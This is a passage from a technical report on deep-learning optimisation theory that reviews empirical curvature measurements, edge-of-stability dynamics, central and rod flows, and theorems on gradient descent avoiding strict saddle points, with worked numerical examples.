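Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, a thesis, tests a layer-wise version of (L₀, L₁)-smoothness. Each layer i has its own constants and its own way of measuring distance. Between weight settings X and Y, the change in the layer's gradient must be at most

(L₀ᵢ + L₁ᵢ‖∇ᵢf(X)‖) · ‖Xᵢ − Yᵢ‖,

where ∇ᵢf is the gradient for layer i and Xᵢ and Yᵢ are that layer's weights.

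This inequality is far too strong to require for all pairs of weight settings. If layer i stays fixed while another layer changes, the right side is zero, so the gradient for layer i would have to stay the same. In the two-weight loss, however, moving from (1, 1) to (1, 2) changes the derivative with respect to a from 0 to 2, although a hasn't moved. Shulgin notes that the proofs need the inequality only between consecutive points of training, where all the layers normally move together.

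In the main experiment, Shulgin trained NanoGPT, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on FineWeb for 5,000 steps. The optimiser was a version of Scion, which moves each layer by a set distance in a norm chosen for that layer. Shulgin estimated the curvature of each layer from consecutive gradients and fitted the two constants, with an extra penalty for underestimating.

The fitted curve followed the estimates closely, and a single constant fit them much worse. The fitted L₀ was close to zero in every layer, and the estimates differed widely between layers. Similar patterns appeared in language models with about 355 and 774 million parameters and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

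Here too, the two gradients came from different batches, and Scion's fixed step length makes this a serious problem. If a layer always moves a distance t, the estimate is the length of the difference between two gradients, divided by t. By the triangle inequality, that is at most the sum of their lengths divided by t. As long as consecutive gradients have similar lengths, the estimate therefore stays below about 2‖∇ᵢf‖/t, and a bound with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 2/t would hold along the path regardless of the curvature.

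A second run used AdamW, the version of Adam most common in language-model training. This problem affects it less because AdamW's step lengths aren't fixed, although they often change slowly. The fitted L₁ for the word-embedding layer was about 20 to 30 times smaller than for other layers, which implies that its steps should be larger by the same factor. In the tuned Scion settings, the embedding layer's steps were 60 times larger (1.08 against 0.018), so the prediction was in the right direction but two to three times too small. This comparison supports using different step sizes for different layers, and is more informative than how closely the curves fit.

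### Measured curvature rises as the step size falls

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, avoided the batch problem by computing both gradients on the same batch. At each step they calculated

‖∇f(θₜ, zₜ) − ∇f(θₜ₋₁, zₜ)‖ / ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖,

where zₜ is the batch at step t. If the loss on every batch were L-smooth, this ratio would never exceed L. They tracked both its running average and its maximum.

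They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections. Each task was run with both stochastic gradient descent with momentum and AdamW, using tuned learning rates. The ratio appeared bounded in every experiment, but the bound was often between 1,000 and 1,000,000. For ordinary gradient descent with L = 1,000,000, the descent lemma would guarantee a decrease in loss only for step sizes below 0.000002.

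The ratio also depended on the learning-rate schedule. It increased towards the end of training on CIFAR-10 and with BERT, where the learning rate decayed towards zero. On ImageNet, it increased whenever the learning rate dropped. With a constant learning rate, the ratio usually fell quickly at first, then rose and levelled off.

Tran and colleagues attribute this to the edge of stability, since 2/η rises as the step size falls. To check this, they trained a tanh network and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and found that the ratio closely followed the sharpness. One therefore can't choose a better step size just by putting a measured L into the descent lemma, because training with smaller steps may lead to a region with a larger L.

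They also tested whether the usual smoothness argument explains progress in training. After each step, they took the dot product of the step with a gradient from a fresh batch at the new point. A negative average would mean that the loss was still falling in the direction of the step. The average was positive in almost every deep learning experiment. GPT-2 was an exception on one dataset, but its average also became positive when they shuffled the data or used a different dataset.

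Tran and colleagues conclude that the standard analysis describes training poorly in practice. That is plausible for proofs that need a negative dot product between the step and the new gradient, but a positive one doesn't contradict the descent lemma. On the loss θ²/2, gradient descent with η = 1.5 moves from θ = 1 to θ = −0.5. The loss falls by 75%, but the step overshoots the minimum, so the dot product is positive. The measurements therefore suggest that steps often overshoot, which can still lower the loss if they aren't too long.

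### Gradient change along descent steps

*Flatland* measured how far the gradient's rate of change stays stable when moving away from a point. The researchers trained six kinds of image network with full-batch gradient descent on subsets of 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and EMNIST (handwritten characters). At steps 0, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, they tried moves of different sizes along the descent direction and computed

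‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w − η∇f(w))‖ / ‖η∇f(w)‖

for values of η from 0.001 to 10. Because they used the same images for both gradients, batch noise did not affect the ratio.

After the start of training, the ratio was generally stable or decreasing for η up to 1, and became unstable around 10. Most of the step sizes their algorithm chose were in the stable range. The results were worse at initialisation, where for some networks, including a wide ResNet-50 on EMNIST, the ratio overflowed to infinity when η exceeded 0.01.

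The paper treats the overflow as proof that these losses have no global smoothness constant along the descent direction, but an overflow shows only that a number became too large for the computer to store. That is enough to rule out a useful constant and to show that a local estimate can fail a short distance away.

The method of choosing step sizes also affected the curvature along the algorithm's path. A line search tries several step sizes and keeps one that meets a test on the loss. When the test required the loss to fall at every step, the sharpness kept rising and the chosen steps shrank. Allowing occasional increases led to larger steps and kept the sharpness orders of magnitude lower. Both runs used the same loss function, so the sharpness differed because they reached different parameter values.

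With squared error averaged over K classes and biases in the last layer, the second derivative of the loss with respect to each bias is exactly 2/K, whatever the other weights are. The sharpness of these networks is therefore always at least 2/K, or 0.2 for ten classes. Some runs with large steps reached this minimum within about 100 steps. The low curvature made large steps safe, but the networks had almost stopped learning, with accuracy stuck at the level of random guessing and over 95% of the units in at least one layer close to zero.

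### How fast the Hessian changes

Tran and colleagues and *Flatland* measure changes in the gradient, so they estimate the size of the Hessian and not its Lipschitz constant L₂. The two can grow at different rates. On the diagonal of the two-weight loss, the sharpness grows like 3t², while the largest third derivative along a unit direction is 3√2·t.

A direct measurement would multiply the Hessian by the same unit vector at two nearby points, using the same data, and divide the size of the change in the result by the distance between the points. Trying more vectors and points can improve the estimate, but it remains a lower bound on the Hessian's Lipschitz constant over a whole region.

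Records of sharpness give a lower bound on L₂ with less computation. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can't change by more than the norm of the change in the matrix, so the change in sharpness divided by the distance moved is at most L₂. For the two-weight loss, moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) raises the sharpness from 2 to 2.63 over a distance of 0.141, which gives a lower bound of about 4.5. The true constant on that segment is about 4.7. The bound could be much looser in a large network, because the Hessian can change a lot without affecting its largest eigenvalue.

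*Flatland* also provides indirect evidence, since its ratio stayed stable for η up to 1. On a smooth loss, this ratio is the length of the vector produced by multiplying the average Hessian along the segment by the step's unit direction. Its stability therefore suggests that the size of the Hessian's effect in that direction changed little, though the resulting vector could have rotated. The roughly cubic error that Itin measured in softplus networks also fits a smoothly changing Hessian. Both results cover only the directions in which training moved, whereas a Lipschitz Hessian limits the change in every direction.

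## What the third derivative does during training

The descent lemma guarantees a falling loss only if the sharpness stays below 2/η during each step. Gradient descent on neural networks often spends much of training at or above this limit, yet the loss keeps falling in the long run. This happens because, when the weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, the third-derivative terms push them towards regions of lower sharpness.

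### Training past the limit of the descent lemma

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors, 2021) reports two stages in full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole training set. In the first stage, called progressive sharpening, the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η. In the second, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovers around 2/η while the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

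*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes one such run, in which a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so the limit on the sharpness was 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, further each time, and the loss started to rise. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200 and the swings shrank. Similar episodes followed, and at around step 3,600 the second-largest eigenvalue reached 200 as well.

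A quadratic model predicts the swings but not the recovery. On the loss ½Sx², each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and S = 210, that factor is −1.1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude by 10% at every step. After 100 steps it is almost 14,000 times larger. The growth continues because the curvature of a quadratic is constant. To predict the recovery, a model needs curvature that depends on the weights, and therefore a nonzero third derivative.

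Keeping the sharpness safely below the limit is possible but slow. The descent lemma guarantees the largest decrease at η = 1/L, which suggests setting the step size to one over the current sharpness. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) compared this rule with fixed step sizes by training ResNet18, an image classifier, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Large fixed step sizes took training to the edge of stability but lowered the loss much faster than this rule did.

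### The gradient of the sharpness

Damian and his co-authors explain the recovery with a formula for how the sharpness changes. Let u be the top eigenvector of the Hessian H, with length one, so that the sharpness is S = uᵀHu. Moving the weights changes both H and u. To first order, the change in u has no effect: a small change du adds 2duᵀHu = 2S(duᵀu), and duᵀu is zero because u keeps length one. Only the change in H remains, so

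∇S = ∇³f(θ)[u, u].

The right side is the third derivative tensor applied twice to u. It is a vector whose ith entry is the sum of (∂³f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ∂θₖ)uⱼuₖ over all j and k. The formula requires the largest eigenvalue to be unique, because the sharpness generally has a kink where two eigenvalues are tied for largest.

The two-weight loss L(a, b) provides a check. At (1, 1), u is (1, 1)/√2, and the entry of ∇S for the weight a is ½(0 + 2·2b + 2a) = 3. The entry for b is also 3, so ∇S = (3, 3). Along the diagonal a = b = t, the sharpness should therefore rise at a rate of (3, 3)·(1, 1) = 6 at t = 1. This matches the derivative of the sharpness on the diagonal, 3t² − 1, which is 6t.

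Now suppose that the weights have swung a distance x along u from a reference point θ*. The gradient there is

∇f(θ* + xu) = ∇f(θ*) + xSu + ½x²∇S + …

The second term causes the swinging. Because of the third term, each gradient step also subtracts ½ηx²∇S from the weights, which is a step of gradient descent on the sharpness S. These steps add up instead of cancelling because x² stays positive even as x changes sign at every step.

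### Two equations and one cycle

Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two numbers. One is the displacement x along u, and the other is y, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Putting S = 2/η + y into the factor 1 − ηS gives the first update:

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ.

The second update has two parts. Ordinary descent changes the sharpness by ηα per step, where α = −∇f·∇S is positive during progressive sharpening. The swings reduce it by ½ηβx², where β = ‖∇S‖². Together,

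yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²).

This simple version treats α and β as constants and assumes that ∇f and ∇S point in directions without curvature. When y is positive, the swings grow. Once |x| passes √(2α/β), they lower the sharpness faster than ordinary descent raises it. When y becomes negative, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again. The two effects balance at y = 0 and |x| = √(2α/β).

For example, if η = 0.02, α = 25 and β = 5,000, the limit on the sharpness is 100 and the balance point is |x| = 0.1. When the sharpness starts at the limit and |x| starts at 0.05, the equations give the following cycle. The last column is x²/η, which is approximately how much the swing adds to the loss.

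| Step | Size of swing | Sharpness | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 100.0 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 102.9 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.101 | 104.4 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.150 | 103.2 | 1.13 |
| 24 | 0.178 | 99.9 | 1.58 |
| 28 | 0.155 | 95.9 | 1.20 |
| 33 | 0.090 | 94.2 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.042 | 96.1 | 0.09 |
| 49 | 0.028 | 100.1 | 0.04 |

The sharpness peaks when the swing passes 0.1, but the swing keeps growing until the sharpness is back below 100. The loss therefore spikes after the sharpness has begun to fall.

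Damian and colleagues also construct a loss with three parameters on which both equations hold exactly:

(2/η + √β·v)x²/2 − αv/√β − z.

Here y = √β·v, and z increases steadily while x and v cycle, so the table shows an actual run of gradient descent.

For very small steps, the equations become the predator–prey equations of ecology, whose cycles repeat exactly. In the example, the sharpness would vary between 96 and 104, and the swing would return to 0.05. With finite steps, the swing returns to 0.028 instead, and the next cycle is larger. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the swings instead settled at the balance point after a few cycles. The two equations lack some form of damping, and a 2026 analysis described below identifies one source.

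### The premises of the theorem

Damian and colleagues prove a more general version of these predictions. They compare gradient descent with a constrained path, which takes ordinary gradient steps but returns after each one to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along u. The theorem assumes the following:

- The loss has three continuous derivatives.
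- The third derivative has size at most ρ₃ and is Lipschitz with constant ρ₄, where ρ₄ is at most a fixed multiple of ηρ₃².
- Only one direction is unstable: the second-largest eigenvalue stays below c/η for some c less than 2.
- Descent raises the sharpness. More precisely, α is positive, −∇f and ∇S are reasonably well aligned, and the part of ∇S perpendicular to u is comparable in size to ρ₃.
- In directions perpendicular to u, the second and third derivatives have much smaller effects than their largest possible values would allow, and the Hessian has no strongly negative eigenvalue.

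The second premise includes what this report calls a Lipschitz Hessian and third-order smoothness. For simplicity, Damian and colleagues state its bounds for all weights, but their proof needs them only near the constrained path. If the bounds had to hold for all weights, the theorem would not apply even to the two-weight loss, whose third derivative has no global bound.

The loss exceeds its value on the constrained path by about x²/η, and a generalised form of the two equations predicts x and the sharpness, up to smaller errors. This explains the uneven progress at the edge of stability. The loss on the constrained path falls steadily because that path obeys its own descent lemma, while the swings add a bounded amount that dominates only over short periods.

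The guarantee holds for a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, where ε = η√α, provided the swings do not become too small. Near the balance point, one cycle takes about 4.4/ε steps, or about 44 steps in the example, where ε is 0.1. The theorem therefore covers a period comparable to one cycle rather than a whole training run.

### Which premises held in practice

Damian and colleagues tested the predictions on a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional network, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also trained a two-layer transformer to classify sentences by sentiment. With squared-error loss, the predicted loss, sharpness and distance from the constrained path closely followed the real values.

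They also plotted the quantities in the premises along the constrained path. For these squared-error runs, they report that the sharpness kept rising under ordinary descent, ε was small, and the bounds on the third and fourth derivatives held. They ensured the premise of a single unstable direction by stopping each run when the second eigenvalue reached 1.9/η. In the vision transformer above, the second eigenvalue reached the limit about 700 steps after the first, so this premise may hold for only part of training.

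The premise about ρ₄ often failed for ResNet18 and for models trained with logistic loss. In those runs, the loss along u was not close to quadratic over the width of a swing. Damian and colleagues therefore derived a generalised prediction that uses the profile of the loss along u instead of a few derivatives at one point. This prediction matched gradient descent in every setting they tried, with both kinds of loss.

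The generalised equations have the same balance point for x, but the sharpness no longer settles at exactly 2/η. If the loss along u falls below the quadratic by ρ₄x⁴/24 and the swings settle at size δ, the sharpness ends up ρ₄δ²/3 below 2/η at the weights and ρ₄δ²/6 above it midway between swings. With η = 0.02, δ = 0.1 and ρ₄ = 600, the sharpness is 98 at the weights and 101 at the midpoint, compared with 2/η = 100. This explains an apparent conflict between papers. Damian and colleagues describe the sharpness at the weights, while Cohen and colleagues measure it at midpoints, so the same loss can appear to deviate from 2/η in opposite directions.

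### Central flow

Predicting every swing is difficult, especially when several eigenvalues are at the limit. With k of them, the equations involve on the order of k² interacting quantities and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues instead describe the average path. Over a short period, x averages to zero but x² averages to some positive number σ². Averaging the expansion of the gradient then gives

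dθ/dt = −η(∇f + ½σ²∇S),

where one unit of time is one step. They choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at 2/η whenever ordinary descent would raise it further. This gives σ² = 2α/β, the square of the balance point above. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. The result is called the *central flow*.

The third derivative enters the flow through ∇S. Substituting the value of σ² shows that, at the limit, the flow follows the negative gradient after removing its component along ∇S. Only the direction of ∇S affects the path. A larger third derivative in this direction makes the swings smaller. In the running example, doubling the length of ∇S would raise α to 50 and β to 20,000, which halves σ² and leaves the flow unchanged. The average added loss, σ²/η, would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

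When several eigenvalues reach the limit, a matrix Σ replaces σ² and gives the average size and direction of the swings. Computing Σ requires the vector ∇³f[uᵢ, uⱼ] for every pair of unstable eigenvectors, including each eigenvector paired with itself. Three unstable eigenvectors require six vectors, which is one reason the method is practical only for small networks.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and Mamba, a more recent sequence model. The image models trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the sequence models learned to sort short lists of numbers. In general, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved quickly away from gradient flow after training reached the edge of stability.

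They also tested gradient flow on the corrected loss f + (η/4)‖∇f‖² from the section on symmetry. Before the edge of stability, it tracked gradient descent slightly more accurately than ordinary gradient flow did. Once training reached the edge of stability, both flows failed to track it. The corrected flow contains the gradient and the Hessian but no third derivative, so it has no term through which swings can lower the sharpness.

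To isolate the effect of the third derivative, Cohen and colleagues ran the central flow for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, with and without the term that lowers curvature. Without the term, RMSProp still kept training stable by adjusting its step sizes, but the weights moved into sharper and sharper regions, where the optimiser took smaller steps and made slower progress. For plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, the term's immediate effect is instead to slow progress, because it removes part of the gradient and so the loss can't fall faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

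The central flow is less accurate with large step sizes, after very large loss spikes, and often with cross-entropy loss. Its derivation is heuristic, so the evidence for the flow comes mainly from these small, full-batch experiments.

### From GELU to ReLU

Because central flow uses third derivatives, Cohen and colleagues chose smooth activations for their main experiments. To see what happens as smoothness is lost, they trained networks with the activation

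uΦ(ku),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. These are the steep GELUs from the gradient-penalty experiments of Dauphin and colleagues, with steepness k and the ordinary GELU at k = 1.

At larger k, the distance between the real weights and the central flow grew faster, and the flow predicted the network's outputs less accurately. But at k = 20, where the activation looks almost identical to a ReLU, the flow still predicted the overall training loss curve.

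These activations are much less smooth by the usual measures. Their largest second derivative is proportional to k, so it rises from 0.80 at k = 1 to 16 at k = 20. Their largest third derivative is proportional to k² and rises from 0.78 to about 312. A bound on the loss's third derivative based on these maximums would be far larger at k = 20, but the loss prediction became only slightly less accurate. One possible reason is that few inputs are close enough to zero for the derivatives to be that large.

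The result shows a trend but does not establish a threshold. Cohen and colleagues note that they have no precise measure of an architecture's smoothness and that max pooling often makes the flow inaccurate. An exact ReLU poses another problem because automatic differentiation would omit singular curvature and any change in it.

### Three time scales

Central flow originally came from an informal averaging argument. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, identifies a limit in which the same flow emerges from a systematic expansion. The loss is

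f = g + εh,

where ε is now a small number that controls the shape of the loss. The function g forms a steep valley with a level floor, and εh gives the floor a gentle slope.

Gradient descent on this loss has three time scales. The weights swing across the valley at every step. The swings grow and shrink in cycles that take a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε, and the drift along the valley takes a number proportional to 1/ε. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the swings become 10 times smaller, the cycles 10 times longer and the drift 100 times slower. As ε approaches zero, the swings vanish and the path approaches the central flow.

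Berthier's simplest example is

g(x, y) = ½(y + ζx)x², with h(x, y) = −x − y.

In this example, y is the position along the valley and also the sharpness on its floor. Descent increases y until it reaches 2/η. To see what happens next, Berthier writes

x = √ε·x₁ + ε·x₂ + … and y = 2/η + √ε·y₁ + ε·y₂ + …,

and collects terms with the same power of ε. At order √ε, x₁ changes sign at each step but keeps its size, called a. At order ε, the terms x₂ and y₂ would grow without limit, and the expansion would break down, unless

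da/dt = ηay₁ and dy₁/dt = η(1 − ½a²),

where t is √ε times the number of steps. These are the equations of Damian and colleagues in continuous time, with α = β = 1.

The next-order terms determine whether the cycles grow or shrink. In the example, two third derivatives have opposing effects on the cycles. The derivative ∂³g/∂x²∂y = 1 lets the swings lower the sharpness, and ∂³g/∂x³ = 3ζ makes the two walls of the valley unequal. The cycles shrink when the second is more than √2 times the first in size, which means ζ² > 2/9. The loss used for the earlier table has no x³ term, so its cycles grow. Berthier leaves open why the losses of real networks have the damping seen in their training runs.

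When two or more eigenvalues are at the limit, the equations usually have no balance point at which each swing keeps a constant size, so fluctuations continue. Berthier observed this in a fully connected GELU network trained on CIFAR-10. The fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at the limit, then settled at a larger size after a second eigenvalue reached the limit.

Without the term −x in h, nothing pushes x away from zero while the sharpness is still low, and x becomes exponentially small. When y passes 2/η, the swings take a long time to grow back, and the sharpness keeps rising in the meantime. In a run with η = 0.3, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.03, the eventual correction was so large that training diverged. Berthier conjectures that central flow needs some disturbance across the valley, such as noise or numerical error. Damian and colleagues switched to 64-bit gradients at the edge of stability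 because small disturbances, such as rounding errors, strongly affect a cycle when its swings are small.

Berthier's derivation matches powers of ε but doesn't bound the terms it leaves out. It therefore gives no limit on how large the third and fourth derivatives may be, and convergence to the central flow remains a well-supported conjecture.

### Rod flow and the edge coupling

A related model, rod flow, averages over only two consecutive steps and keeps the cycles that central flow averages away. It treats the weights before and after a step as the ends, m + δ and m − δ, of a rod with midpoint m. The midpoint moves against the average gradient at the two ends.

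Rod flow uses only first derivatives, but on a smooth loss it includes the effect of the third. The average of the gradients at the two ends is

∇f(m) + ½∇³f(m)[δ, δ] + …,

and the second term is the same push towards lower sharpness as before. The omitted terms contain the fifth and higher odd derivatives. Central flow drops them, while rod flow keeps them automatically.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both models from one function of two weight settings, which they credit to Litman:

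A(w, w′) = f(w) + f(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇f(w), so one gradient step takes w to w′. Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero means that the next step returns to w. The critical points of this *edge coupling* are therefore exactly the points that gradient descent leaves unchanged and the pairs of points between which it alternates.

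This fact doesn't depend on a Taylor expansion. For the loss ½(|w| + 1)² with η = 0.2, setting w = c and w′ = −c gives c + 1 = 10c, so c is about 0.111. Gradient descent alternated between these two points, c and −c, in the section on ReLU kinks. Their midpoint is the kink, so the loss has no third-order expansion there. This example shows that the edge coupling can describe some oscillations that central flow cannot, but it is one-dimensional and doesn't establish that rod flow is accurate for ReLU networks.

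Regis and Chewi obtain rod flow by decreasing a centred version of the coupling with respect to the midpoint and increasing it with respect to δ. To obtain central flow, they first replace the loss near each midpoint with its quadratic approximation. The Hessian in that approximation depends on the midpoint, so differentiating it with respect to the midpoint reintroduces the third derivative of the loss.

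They use the same construction for momentum and Adam. For a fully connected network trained with AdamW, both flows followed the real weights more accurately than a flow that ignores the swings. Berthier compared central flow with the original rod flow and two similar models. The improvements in accuracy were only minor, because the predicted cycles often had the wrong size or timing. The original rod flow could also miss the start of the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi attribute this to a subtle error in its formulation and correct it.

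The approaches need different amounts of smoothness:

| Approach | Derivatives it uses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem of Damian and colleagues | Up to the third, with a Lipschitz bound on the third | Proof, for a limited number of steps |
| Central flow | Up to the third | Averaging argument and experiments |
| Multiple time scales | Up to the third, and the fourth for damping | Formal expansion |
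| Rod flow | First, at both ends of the rod | Model of consecutive steps and experiments |
| Critical points of the edge coupling | First, at both points | Exact identity |

### Cubic and quartic errors within a step

The third derivative also determines how well a quadratic approximation predicts the loss along one training step. For a smooth loss, the error after a fraction s of the step is approximately

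as³ + bs⁴.

The cubic part comes from the third derivative at the start of the step, and the quartic part comes from changes in the third derivative during the step.

Itin measured these errors in softplus networks trained with mini-batches and momentum. The test described earlier divides the slope of the error at the end of the step by the error itself. In the cubic-plus-quartic model, this ratio is (3a + 4b)/(a + b), or 3 plus the quartic share of the total error. The values of 2.8 to 2.9 on CIFAR-10 therefore correspond to a quartic share of about −20% to −10%, so a cubic error alone is a reasonable approximation there.

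On CIFAR-100, a substantial quartic part was needed to account for the measurements. The third derivative must therefore have changed noticeably within single steps, so a cubic approximation, which holds it constant, would give an inaccurate estimate of the error. Both results came from networks with the same softplus activation, so the smoothness of the activation function alone doesn't determine how accurate a cubic approximation is.

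Itin's runs differ from the full-batch experiments in this section because mini-batch noise and momentum also affect the steps. Itin measured the loss along the steps the optimiser took, not how the weights behave near the limit 2/η. But the runs also suggest that a cubic approximation may be too simple, as it was over the width of a swing in the runs with logistic loss.

### Why a bound is a different matter

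Third-order terms govern the dynamics at the edge of stability in these experiments, but this doesn't mean that the third derivative is bounded across all weights. Such a bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-stabilisation.

A Lipschitz Hessian isn't sufficient for self-stabilisation because it limits the third derivative only from above. The loss ½Sx² has a third derivative of zero, yet gradient descent on it diverges whenever S exceeds 2/η. Self-stabilisation needs ∇S to be large enough to counter progressive sharpening. For a given gradient and angle between −∇f and ∇S, the squared size of the swings at which the two effects balance is inversely proportional to the length of ∇S, so a very small third derivative allows very large swings. The theorem therefore requires ∇S to be comparable to ρ₃, which a Lipschitz Hessian doesn't guarantee.

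The condition on the fourth derivative can hold without a global bound because it compares ρ₄ with ηρ₃², and both can grow together. For a network that divides its weight vector w by its length, the nth derivative of the loss scales as 1/‖w‖ⁿ, so neither the third nor the fourth derivative has a global bound. But at the edge of stability η equals 2 divided by the sharpness, so η scales as ‖w‖². Then ηρ₃² and ρ₄ both scale as 1/‖w‖⁴, and their ratio doesn't depend on the length of w. Damian and colleagues prove that with weight decay, minima of such losses with sharpness 2/η satisfy this condition and several of the theorem's other premises, including rising sharpness.

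The two-weight loss shows the same balance between ρ₄ and ηρ₃² at its minima when η equals 2 divided by the sharpness. At (1, 1), η is 1, ρ₃ is about 4.2 and ρ₄ is 3, so the ratio of ρ₄ to ηρ₃² is 0.17. At (10, 0.1), η is about 0.02 and ρ₃ is about 23, so the ratio is 0.28. It stays close to 0.28 at minima farther out, even though ρ₃ grows without limit. However, the premise that sharpness is rising fails at these minima because the gradient is zero.

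## Theorems about escaping saddle points

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some direction. Several theorems guarantee that gradient descent avoids such points or leaves them quickly. The original proofs assume an L-smooth loss, and those that bound the number of steps also assume a Lipschitz Hessian. For ordinary networks, neither assumption holds over the whole parameter space. Recent work has removed the L-smoothness assumption from the avoidance theorem, but the bounds on the number of steps still depend on how fast the Hessian changes in the region training passes through.

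### Strict saddles and second-order stationary points

A saddle is *strict* if the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue. The two-weight loss L(a, b) has a strict saddle at a = b = 0, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The loss falls along a = b and rises along a = −b. In this literature, strict saddles also include local maxima with a negative eigenvalue.

An algorithm reaches such points only approximately, so the theorems need a tolerance ε. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, call θ an ε-second-order stationary point if

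‖∇f(θ)‖ ≤ ε and every eigenvalue of ∇²f(θ) is at least −√(ρε),

where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, called L₂ in the first section.

The square root comes from the Lipschitz Hessian. If the curvature in some direction is −γ, it stays negative for a distance of at least γ/ρ. In the worst case, it rises linearly to zero over that distance. Starting from zero slope, the loss then falls by γ³/(3ρ²) and its slope reaches a magnitude of γ²/(2ρ). A slope of about ε therefore corresponds to a curvature of about −√(ρε).

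At (0.001, 0.001), for example, the gradient of the two-weight loss has length 0.0014. The point passes a gradient-only test with ε = 0.01, although the loss there is almost 0.5 and the minimum is 0. It fails the second-order test if ρ is below 100, because the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is close to −1.

### Random starts avoid strict saddles

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, prove that gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. They assume that:

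- the loss is twice continuously differentiable
- its gradient is Lipschitz everywhere, with constant L
- the step size η is constant and below 1/L
- the starting point is random, and no set of zero volume has positive probability.

They do not assume a Lipschitz Hessian. The theorem also leaves open whether a run converges at all.

The first part of the proof concerns the area around the saddle. There, one step multiplies a small displacement by approximately I − ηH, where H is the Hessian. Because H is symmetric, the displacement splits along the eigenvectors of H, as it does near a minimum, and the component along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ, which is larger than 1. The stable manifold theorem, which here needs a continuous Hessian, then shows that runs can stay near the saddle forever only if they start on a lower-dimensional surface, which has zero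 volume.

A run might also start far away and reach that surface later, so the proof traces the surface back one step at a time. This is where it uses L-smoothness. If a gradient step took two points x and y to the same place, then

‖x − y‖ = η‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ηL‖x − y‖,

which is impossible for different points when ηL < 1. The step therefore has an inverse, which is also smooth, and tracing a set of zero volume backwards gives another set of zero volume.

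The two-weight loss has no global L, and its gradient step is not one-to-one. Each step multiplies a + b by 1 − η(ab − 1). Runs that start on the line a = −b stay on it and converge to the saddle if η is small. Points on the hyperbola ab = 1 + 1/η land on that line after one step. With η = 0.1, for example, a run from a = b = √11 lands on the saddle in one step. But the line and the hyperbola both have zero area, so the theorem's conclusion still holds here even though its premise of a global L fails.

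### Avoidance without a Lipschitz gradient

Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, prove that for any twice continuously differentiable loss, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant step size.

Their proof requires I − ηH to be invertible only at almost all weights. At fixed weights, this matrix is singular only when η is the reciprocal of an eigenvalue of H, which happens for at most d step sizes. The pairs of weights and step size that make the matrix singular therefore have zero volume, so for almost every η, the weights that make it singular also have zero volume.

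The exceptional step sizes can be very bad. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, give the example

f(θ) = ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 for |θ| ≤ 2, and θ² elsewhere.

With η = 0.5, the first step from any start with |θ| > 2 reaches θ = 0, which is a local maximum. Any other step size avoids this. With η = 0.25, for example, the first step only halves θ.

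Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar also extend the backward-tracing step to networks with piecewise analytic activations, including ReLU. Their extension covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, with full-batch or mini-batch gradients, again for almost every step size. The local part of the proof still requires a continuous Hessian near the saddle, so the full argument applies to strict saddles of ReLU networks that lie between activation boundaries, but not to those on a boundary.

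Removing the limit η < 1/L matters because training often uses larger steps. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) had raised the limit to 2/L under an extra condition. Musat and Boumal also cover a line search, which shrinks a trial step until the loss falls enough. Their version stops resetting the trial step when the gradient is small, so the step size settles if the run converges.

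These results do not extend to non-strict saddles. On x³, gradient descent with η = 0.1 converges to x = 0 from any start between 0 and 1, although the loss is lower at every x < 0.

### Perturbed gradient descent

Avoiding a saddle in the limit can still take a very long time. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) shows this for gradient descent without added noise. Jin and colleagues add noise and obtain a much better bound. Their algorithm works as follows:

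1. While the gradient is large, take ordinary gradient steps.
2. When the gradient becomes small, move to a random point in a small ball around the current weights.
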